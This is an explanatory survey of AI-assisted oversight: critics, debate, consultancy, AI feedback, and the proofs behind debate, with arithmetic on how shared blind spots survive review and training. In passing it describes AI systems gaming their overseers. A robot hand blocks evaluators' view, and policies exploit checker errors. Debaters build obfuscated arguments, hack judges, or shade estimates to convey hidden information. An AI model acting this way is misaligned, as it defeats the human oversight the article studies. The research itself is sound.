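# AI-assisted oversight and shared blind spots: debate, AI critiques and AI feedback

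## How AI models help people supervise other AI models

AI-assisted oversight means using AI models to help people judge the work of other AI models. Developers need these judgements to catch bad outputs before anyone relies on them, and to train models, since much of a modern model's training consists of rewarding outputs that a judge approves. Researchers often call the field scalable oversight, meaning supervision that keeps working when the supervised system is better at the task than its supervisors. Several of the main proposals date from 2018. By late 2025, OpenAI was running an AI reviewer over every change its engineers proposed to its code, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

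The model under supervision is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The judge is the person or other model whose verdict on an output counts.

### Where unaided supervision runs out

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the problem. A user asked ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". The path of a file in a directory named /safedir_old starts the same way, so the function opens that file too. A link inside the safe directory can also lead out of it. But the code looks right, and a reviewer who tries it on a few ordinary files will see it work.

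The code in that study was mostly short. Its reviewers, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each review. They still missed many bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to brief reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. None of these problems gets better as programs grow. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a person who has to judge whether a million lines of very complicated code, written by a model, are safe to run.

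Lack of time is only one reason people miss errors in a model's work. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Sometimes evaluators see too little to judge correctly. In another case the paper cites, people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object, and the hand learned to block their view of the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. People may also rate a wrong answer more highly because the model sounds confident.

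### Training on human verdicts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual way to turn people's judgements into training, and the methods below all modify it. It has three steps. First, people look at outputs of the policy, typically two answers to the same request, and record which they prefer. Second, developers train a reward model to predict those preferences. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

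P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The chance that a person prefers A is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy.

So even in RLHF, the reward during training comes from a model. People supply perhaps tens of thousands of labels, and a reward model trained on those labels scores everything the policy writes afterwards. If the labellers regularly approve functions like the one above, the reward model will learn to give them high scores too.

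### A critic that advises the judge

A critic is a model that points out flaws in an output but leaves the decision to the judge. McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, which takes a question and an answer and comments on specific passages it quotes from the answer. In the file function, it flagged the "starts with" test as insecure and named a safer one.

The critic was trained with RLHF, with one addition. Contractors took code that a model had written, inserted a subtle bug, and explained the bug as if they had found it in review. To keep the bugs hard to find, they were also asked to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew of at least one real bug, they could tell a critique that found it from one that only sounded thorough. On unaltered code, labellers may be unable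 to confirm an obscure complaint or notice what a critique has left out. A reward model was trained to predict the contractors' ratings, and the critic was trained against that reward model.

Contractors began each review with a form that already contained the critic's comments. They often kept or deleted these comments and less often added new ones, then submitted the result as their own review.

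A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also invents more of them. To manage this tradeoff, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI generated 28 candidate critiques and chose among them by a reward model's score plus an adjustable bonus for each highlighted passage. Raising the bonus gives longer critiques that miss fewer bugs but raise more false alarms. The team did not know which setting would be best for training a policy.

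### Debate and consultancy

A critique can be wrong, and a person who could not find the flaw in an answer may not find the one in the critique either. A second critic could check the first, and a third could check the second. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extends this chain into a debate, in which two models attack each other's arguments until a person can decide.

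Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One side's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each debater only for winning. The reward does not depend on ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the debaters and the judge.

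Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a point the judge had forgotten. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, which leaves out most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. After training, developers can drop the debate and use the model's opening answer.

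The case for debate depends on the claim that it is harder for a debater to lie than for its opponent to refute the lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any real setting as an empirical question, though they also prove a result about idealised debaters.

Experiments usually change the rules of debate somewhat. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. In their reading tasks, the debaters had the whole article, but the judge saw only their arguments and the quotations in them. The judge also had a tool to confirm that each quotation was genuine. The debaters could reason in private before arguing. In a variant called open debate, one debater argues for the answer the model would have given anyway, which is closer to how a model being trained would behave.

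Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. The judge questions the model for a fixed number of rounds and then decides. Experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, to imitate a bad case of RLHF in which the feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the judge does better with debate than with consultancy, the judge has gained something from hearing an opponent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a fairly low bar, because a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a poor adviser. They therefore also measured how well the judge did with no help. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

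### AI feedback in place of human labels

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, goes a step further and has a model give the verdicts. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out the procedure at Anthropic, another AI developer. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten ones. The feedback stage then ran as follows:

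1. People write principles. Bai and colleagues used 16, one of which asks which response is less harmful and more like that of a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person".
2. The policy writes two responses to each prompt.
3. A feedback model reads the prompt, both responses and one principle drawn at random, laid out as a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it gives to the letters A and B become the label. If it finds A three times as likely as B, the label is 75% for A.
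4. A reward model (Bai and colleagues call it a preference model) learns from these labels.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the policy against the reward model, exactly as in RLHF.

A model provided only the harmlessness labels, 182,831 of them. People provided the 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness. In step 3, when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it assigned almost all the probability to one letter, and the trained policy behaved in extreme ways. The team got better behaviour by limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

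Some developers skip the fourth step and use a model judge's score for each answer directly as the reward. A common algorithm then samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the judge passes two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25, so those two are 0.75 above it and the other six are 0.25 below. The update then makes the two more likely, whether or not they are correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, note that this algorithm amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including false endorsements, which are verdicts that accept a wrong output.

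With AI critiques or debate, a person still gives the verdict, while in RLAIF people write the principles and choose the feedback model. But debate does not always rely on a human judge. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues already suggested training a model to predict the human verdict on most debates. Kenton and colleagues replaced human judges entirely with a weak judge, a model less capable at the task than the debaters.

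Some tasks have checkable answers and don't need a judge of this kind. Instead, a program determines the reward by comparing the policy's final answer with an answer key or running the policy's code against a set of tests. These checkers still make mistakes. For example, one that compares text character by character will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". According to Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

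### Random and systematic error

Every judge makes mistakes, and they matter more when they follow a pattern. Suppose an answer deserves 5 out of 10, but its confident tone leads every rater to add a point. Individual ratings also vary randomly by about 2 points. The average of 100 ratings will be about 6, give or take 0.2. With 10,000 ratings, it will still be about 6, give or take 0.02. The random error averages out over many labels, but the systematic error of one point remains.

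Having raters work independently does not remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which offers a hypothesis and no new data, argues that independent influences centred on a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent push in one direction remains even when no rater affects another. Much the same holds for a debate that consults people on small sub-questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, observes that a protocol can overcome noise by asking often enough, but has to find different questions to ask when the error is systematic.

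In training the difference can be dramatic. Take a checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and flip its verdict at random 40% of the time. Right answers now earn 0.6 on average and wrong answers 0.4. In general, if ρ⁺ is the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers and ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects right ones, the gap between the two averages is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

which is 0.2 here. The signal is weaker but still points the right way, and it vanishes only when the flips reach 50%. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. (Another model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance is not universal.)

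A policy can learn to trigger some of a checker's errors. In a separate arithmetic experiment in the same survey, the checker wrongly accepted answers because they contained the word "python", and the share of problems that the policy solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. This is reward hacking, in which reward rises because of the checker's errors while true quality stalls or falls.

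### When the helper has the same gap

A blind spot is a kind of error that a judge or critic regularly fails to notice. The reviewer who does not know why a "starts with" test is unsafe has one, and a critic can help by pointing out the problem. But critics have blind spots too, and McAleese and colleagues warn that they may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones.

The problem is worse if the critic shares the policy's blind spots. Suppose the critic and the policy are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on 1%. If they are both wrong on 6%, most of those cases are shared errors, beyond what their separate error rates predict. The critic is still 90% accurate on questions in general, but it misses 60% of the policy's mistakes, which are the ones it is meant to find.

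There are reasons to expect AI reviewers to share blind spots with the models they review. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. A model can also pick up another's mistakes in training. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that a strong model often agreed with its weak supervisor at a noticeably higher rate than the supervisor was right, which can only happen if it agrees with some of the supervisor's errors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues add in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that training for human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A person checking the models' work may then struggle to notice what both models missed.

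Repeating the same feedback for many rounds can cause lock-in, where a bias settles at a level that further rounds do not lower. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) analyses an extreme case, in which a policy is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. If five of eight sampled answers make the same mistake and two are right, only the five are rewarded, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the mistake in the next round. Lowering a locked-in bias requires information from outside the loop, such as labels from expert checks or executed tests, which are called anchor labels.

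### Measuring the help

To test whether these methods work, researchers need tasks where the judge cannot identify the right answer unaided but someone else can. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a design for this from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model using the oversight method being tested, without help from experts. Once they are satisfied, experts compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. The researchers then revise the method and repeat the process. In Cotra's illustration, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical text.

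Most experiments simplify this. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions whose answers were already known, and let participants talk to the model but not retrain it. The non-experts also have to be weaker than the model, which can be hard to arrange. For one task, the researchers gave people five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Even so, one participant in five on each task beat the model unaided, and the researchers dropped those two people. Dropping them kept the non-experts weaker than the model but made it harder to see cases where the model's help does no good. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applied the sandwiching design to non-experts who direct AI-written software by describing what they want.

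Such tests measure leverage, which is the accuracy gained for the same human effort or the human effort saved for the same accuracy. For example, a reviewer gains leverage by finding 70 bugs in a day instead of 60, or by finding the same 60 in half a day.

A raw gain in accuracy says little without knowing how much there was to gain. Burns and colleagues therefore introduced the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a baseline and a ceiling that a method covers:

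performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

If the baseline is 60%, the method reaches 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the method has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half the gap. In their experiments, the baseline was the weak supervisor's own accuracy, and the ceiling was the strong model's accuracy after training on ground truth. Other studies use other reference points, so two figures can be compared only if their baselines and ceilings are comparable. The measure also doesn't show how large the gap is. A method that raises accuracy from 78% to 79% under a ceiling of 80% has also recovered half the gap, but when the gap is that narrow, a few more right or wrong answers would change the figure greatly.

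## What the proofs about debate guarantee

The proofs about debate describe an idealised game in which the debaters play as well as possible and the judge is a computer program that never makes mistakes. They show how much harder the questions settled by debate can be than those the judge could settle alone. Irving and colleagues gave the first such proof in 2018, using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size.

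### Why a weak judge can settle hard questions

A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the winner of a length-limited game of Go under perfect play. A program can try every possible game in turn, which takes exponentially long, while keeping only the current game in memory. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but nearly all complexity theorists believe it is.

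A polynomial-time judge working alone can decide the problems in P. If a single model hands it solutions to check, it can decide those in NP. Irving and colleagues showed that with two debaters and a polynomial number of turns, the reach extends to PSPACE. For any problem in that class, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play leads to the right answer. Their proof is short, because a textbook theorem already lets us write every PSPACE problem in the form

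∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question and H is a quick final check, which corresponds to the judge in a debate. The formula means that Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next move, and so on, until the check comes out in her favour.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small case, the question is how many primes are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven.

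1. Alice must split her total. She claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The judge confirms that 4 + 3 = 7, and Bob disputes the second half.
2. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob again disputes the second half.
3. Alice claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob disputes 14–15.
4. Alice claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

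If Alice's total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, so Bob always has something to attack. If she had said six, the correct total, she could have defended every split. It takes four splits to get from sixteen numbers down to one, and only a hundred to get there from 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, which is far too many for anyone to go through. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number.

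Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, Alice has to know the count in every range, and Bob has to know which half is false. The theorem also lets us pick a judge to suit the problem, but the people who judge real debates already have their own beliefs.

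### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debaters with limited computing power may know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, encountered this problem when they had people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a few fatal errors that neither side can locate. To build one, the debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater asserts the sub-claim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost anything.

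Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is easy to show is not prime but extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it has none. One of those two claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could find the factors by repeated halving, just as Bob found the 15. So the opponent can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, since the opponent could explain to the judge why factoring is hard. In the physics arguments, they found nothing similar that the opponent could point to.

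Spot checks help little, because a judge who checks ten random steps of a 1,000-step argument with one flaw will miss the flaw 99% of the time. The judge can't reject all long arguments either, because honest ones are often long too, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that they contain a hidden flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters are limited, a judge can trust roughly those conclusions whose supporting argument the debaters could have checked in full. They believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument small enough for that. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to P reduces the guarantee from PSPACE to MA, a version of NP in which the checker may use random numbers.

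### Saving human time within that limit

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept such a limit and ask how little human effort debate requires. In their protocols, the honest debater needs to do only a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers.

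Suppose a model drafts a long contract and writes out a step-by-step argument that each passage does what the client wants. The opposing model reads all of it and points to one step as wrong. A person judges only that step. If every step is correct, the opponent has no error to point to.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version of the protocol for inconsistent judges. For each step, Alice estimates the probability that the answer is yes. If Bob objects to an estimate, the verifier collects many human judgements of that step and compares them with Alice's estimate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates this protocol with its constants. The verifier needs 192 × d² × log 100 judgements, where d is 150K rounded up and K measures how far small shifts in the human answers can move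 the final result. With K = 1 and a natural logarithm, that comes to about 20 million judgements of a single step. The figure is constant in that a longer contract does not raise it. Proofs of this kind seldom try to keep such constants small, but the theorem is clearly not a guide to how many judges to hire in practice.

Holland and colleagues also point out that the debaters have some freedom even when the verdict is correct. Because the protocol tolerates small inaccuracies in Alice's estimates, she can shade them a little in each round to convey information about an unrelated matter and still win. The guarantee therefore covers the verdict but not everything else the judge may take away from the debate.

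The main requirement is that the model can write out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may fail because a computation that is short in the model's own terms can be too long for the model to write out in human terms. The debaters would then have to explore a huge argument without writing it down, and obfuscated arguments would become a problem again.

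### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) respond by no longer requiring the opponent to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true. The prover, which gains by exposing bad estimates, then challenges one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

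In the argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, the estimator can give each step a 99.9% probability of being true. If the steps were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the estimator does not have to accept the conclusion. A prover that also cannot locate the flaw cannot exploit those estimates.

However, an honest prover with a sound 1,000-step argument may face the same estimates. To win, she would have to show that 99.9% should have been 100%, a difference too small to demonstrate. The protocol therefore assumes stability, meaning that slight changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims have little effect on the verdict on the main claim. It also assumes that the claim breaks down, within a polynomial number of levels, into pieces the judge can settle, and that the estimator has learned its best response to the way the prover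 argues.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain stability with a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support her. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and catch her about a quarter of the time. If she says that exactly 50 support her, a single false one overturns the majority, and Bob may have to check them all. Li and colleagues' protocol lets Bob win outright by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

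If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, a single debate catches a lie at least one time in 64, and 200 debates catch it about 96% of the time. Checking every sub-claim at the bottom would mean 99³ checks, or nearly a million. In this protocol, honest play is the best strategy on every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over questions. The estimator's winning strategy can depend in complicated ways on what the prover does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems while treating human judgement as a black box.

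A best response that exists in theory may still be hard to learn. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) built prover-estimator debate from two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and trained them on reading-comprehension questions, with larger models in place of the human judge. In each of up to 100 iterations, they adjusted the estimator to make its probabilities more accurate, and in every fifth iteration they also updated the prover by reinforcement learning. The debates did not become more truthful. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that carried no information.

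Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training finds, and argue that small scale does not fully explain it. Their evidence on scale is weak, since the small prover received at most 20 updates and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Still, the theorem assumes that the players reach equilibrium, and here they did not. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports better results with a different protocol, but it also treats exploitation of the judge as the default unless the rules restrict the debaters.

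### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. For a question of n bits, the paper proves that on the order of log n bits are enough for everything debate can efficiently decide. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, or PSPACE with a fixed hint allowed for each question length.) If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge also needs at least log n bits. This is because a judge that reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on those already read, has fewer than 2^ℓ positions it could ever read, and these must include all n bits of the question.

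For a problem that a circuit of s logic gates can compute, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. If s is 1,048,576 (2²⁰), the gate's number takes 20 bits and the values take three, so the judge reads 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long. For a circuit a thousand times larger, the judge reads 33 bits.

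The general theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. Checking a logic gate is mechanical, while a one-bit answer about whether a contract clause is fair could take a lawyer an hour. The efficiency makes each check matter more, because the verdict depends on one small judgement at a place a debater chose.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the debate is again about counting primes, this time up to 100, and the judge tests any number above 5 only by trying to divide it by 2, 3 and 5. This judge is right about 97 of the 100 numbers. It is wrong about 49, 77 and 91, whose smallest prime factor is 7. If Alice gives the true count of 25, Bob can steer the dispute to 49. Alice says that 49 is not prime, the judge finds no divisor, and Bob wins. If Alice says 28, she can defend every split. Two perfect debaters will therefore answer 28, and the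 theorem still holds, because 28 is the number of primes according to this judge.

Irving describes debate as a way to speed up a computation made of human judgements that is too large for anyone to carry out in full. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may already give unsafe answers, and reaching them faster does not help. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate, similarly requires systematic error in the judging to stay below some limit. How low that limit must be remains an open question.

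UK AISI proposed a way to tolerate some systematic error. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without knowing which ones, and lets Bob overwrite the human answers to any ε of the questions. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds under the worst such changes. With ε at 3%, she could not defend an exact count of the primes up to 100, since changing the answer on whether one number is prime changes the total, but she could defend the claim that there are fewer than 40.

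It is hard to decide which questions to measure ε on. People may err on 3% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters bring them mostly questions from that 3%, as Bob did with 49. A commenter on the proposal also asked how to measure ε on questions with no known answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time could provide some evidence, and that developers might otherwise raise ε until the protocol stopped being useful and then lower it a little. The second method would choose ε without measuring how often people are wrong.

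Errors in judging can also do disproportionate damage while the debaters are learning. Most of the theory assumes that debaters already know how the judge will respond. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, questions arrive one at a time, and the debaters propose an answer and argue. They then learn only whether the judge found the case convincing, not what the correct answer was.

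Suppose that with a perfect judge the best learner makes at most d mistakes in total. Lechner and colleagues proved that for some problems, k misjudged rounds force every learner to make on the order of dk mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly and k of them are wrong, the total is about k plus terms that grow more slowly. We would expect dk mistakes if every false verdict made the learner start again. If d = 10 and the judge errs in 1,000 of 100,000 rounds, then, leaving constants aside, ordinary learning leads to little more than 1,000 mistakes, while learning by debate can lead to 10,000. A judge who is wrong in 1% of rounds can therefore leave the learner wrong in 10% of them, and more rounds need not lower that rate.

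This is a worst case, and real problems may be easier. But Lechner and colleagues found another gap between playing and learning. In some cases, adversarial debaters can never learn the right answers, although debaters who cooperate to find out what the judge accepts can learn them while making only a constant number of mistakes.

### Would a jury help?

One response to a fallible judge is to use several and take a majority vote. The classical argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: the jurors choose between two options, are equally competent, are each more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three jurors and 92% with eleven.

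Correlated errors weaken the effect. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the variance of a panel's vote:

variance = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

In this formula, ε is each judge's error rate, K is the number of judges, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.5, nine judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent judges would, and a panel of any size reduces it no more than two independent judges would.

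A shared bias is worse still, because it can make each juror more likely to be wrong than right on a particular question. Adding jurors then makes the majority less likely to be right. If each juror is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata apply this to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Judge hacking is when debaters learn to exploit the judge's errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports their argument that majority voting preserves a bias the jurors share, however many jurors there are. They also argue that the standard for a jury should be its reliability on the worst claim debaters can steer it to, rather than its average accuracy, because debaters can choose which claims reach it. A jury that is right 92% of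 the time on typical questions may fail on the kind of question that decides a debate.

The proofs leave four design questions open: how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury must be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix people with models. The theory directly supports diversity, because jurors with different blind spots are harder to fool with one claim. Deliberation might let one informed juror correct the rest, or it might lead that juror to give in. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found signs of informed jurors giving in on panels built from a single model.

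### A false belief that nobody contests

Suppose that Alice and Bob also use the judge's faulty test for primes. Alice answers 28, and Bob gets the same result, so he has no reason to object. In doubly-efficient debate, once training is over, users trust Alice's output without consulting a person as long as Bob raises no objection. Even if the dispute reached 49, the judge would confirm the error. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they define the correct answer in terms of the judge's own answers. They guarantee that debate reaches the answer the judge would have reached after examining everything, which here is 28.

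A debater who knows the judge is wrong can sometimes help. Bob might point out that 7 × 7 = 49, and a judge who can multiply would then change its mind. But as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Bob also needs a reason to correct the judge. He is rewarded for winning, so if his own case depends on the same false belief, he does better not to mention it.

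UK AISI's error-tolerant protocol is the exception, because Bob can overwrite an answer without knowing whether it is false. It protects against an error that nobody has noticed, provided that the error affects no more than the assumed fraction of questions, ε. A false belief can easily affect more. For example, testing whether a number is prime by dividing only by 2, 3 and 5 gives the wrong result for 3% of the numbers up to 100, but for about 19% of the numbers up to a million. If developers set ε by testing the judge on numbers up to 100, which are easy to check by hand, it would be about six times too low for numbers up to a million.

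## Why a shared bias survives repeated feedback

Someone who tests for primes by dividing only by 2, 3 and 5 will call 49 a prime however many times they repeat the test. The same problem arises in training, where a policy may get many rounds of feedback from a model judge that makes some of the same mistakes as the policy. Simple arithmetic shows what happens to those shared mistakes in one review, in one round of training and over many rounds, and how far true labels can correct them.

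### Errors that pass review

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers and gets 200 wrong. A critic passes every right answer but catches only some of the wrong ones. If it misses 20% of errors, whatever their cause, 40 wrong answers get through, or 4% of all answers. If it shares the policy's blind spots and misses 70% of these errors, 140 get through, or 14%.

The shared blind spots also make the critic's approval weaker evidence that an answer is right. Before any review, an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. The independent critic approves 840 answers, 40 of them wrong, so an approved answer has a 4.8% chance of being wrong. The critic with shared blind spots approves 940, 140 of them wrong, so the chance is 14.9%. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times as likely the critic is to approve a right answer as a wrong one. That ratio is 1/0.2 = 5 for the independent critic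 and 1/0.7, or about 1.4, for the critic with shared blind spots.

A developer who looks only at agreement would choose the worse critic, because it agrees with the policy on 94% of answers, while the independent critic agrees on only 84%. Without ground truth, high agreement could mean that the policy is good or that the critic has the same gaps as the policy.

As with jurors, adding critics helps only if they miss different things. Three independent critics in a row would cut the 200 errors to 40, then 8, then one or two. Three copies of the critic with shared blind spots would leave the same 140 errors as one copy. If the developer wrongly counted each of the copies' three approvals as independent evidence with a ratio of 5, it would estimate a 0.2% chance of an error, when the true figure is still 14.9%.

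Review can also hide how often the policy errs, which *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls masking. If a policy is right 66.7% of the time and a corrector fixes 70% of its errors, the delivered work is right 90% of the time. Someone who judges the policy by the delivered work will think it is 35% more accurate than it is. Azevedo therefore recommends using a model's uncorrected output to decide how much autonomy to give it. But someone still has to recognise the errors. In the illustration above, the critic with shared blind spots reports only 60 errors in 1,000 answers, so the policy seems to be wrong 6% of the time instead of 20%.

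### How training amplifies a biased score

In training, the judge's verdicts also change what the policy does next. We can write the judge's score for an answer as

score = true value + bias + noise

Since the noise averages out, a reward model trained on many such scores learns the true value plus the bias. If training then finds the exact optimum under the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, the result is

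new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The old probability comes from the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means we rescale the results to add up to 1. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

In a toy case, the policy gives a flawed answer 20% of the time and a sound one 80%. The flawed answer is worth 0.3 less than the sound one, but the judge overrates it by 0.8, so it scores 0.5 higher. With β = 0.25, training multiplies the flawed answer's odds by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, which raises them from 0.25 to 1.85, a probability of 65%. An unbiased judge would have multiplied the odds by exp(−0.3/0.25), or about 0.3, and reduced the probability to 7%.

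The effect of later rounds depends on the reference model. If every round starts again from the original model and the judge has not changed, the calculation gives 65% each time. If every round instead uses the latest policy as its reference, the odds grow by another factor of 7.4 each time.

| Share of flawed answers | Biased judge, fixed reference | Biased judge, moving reference | Unbiased judge, moving reference |
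|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After round 1 | 65% | 65% | 7% |
| After round 2 | 65% | 93% | 2% |
| After round 3 | 65% | 99% | 0.7% |

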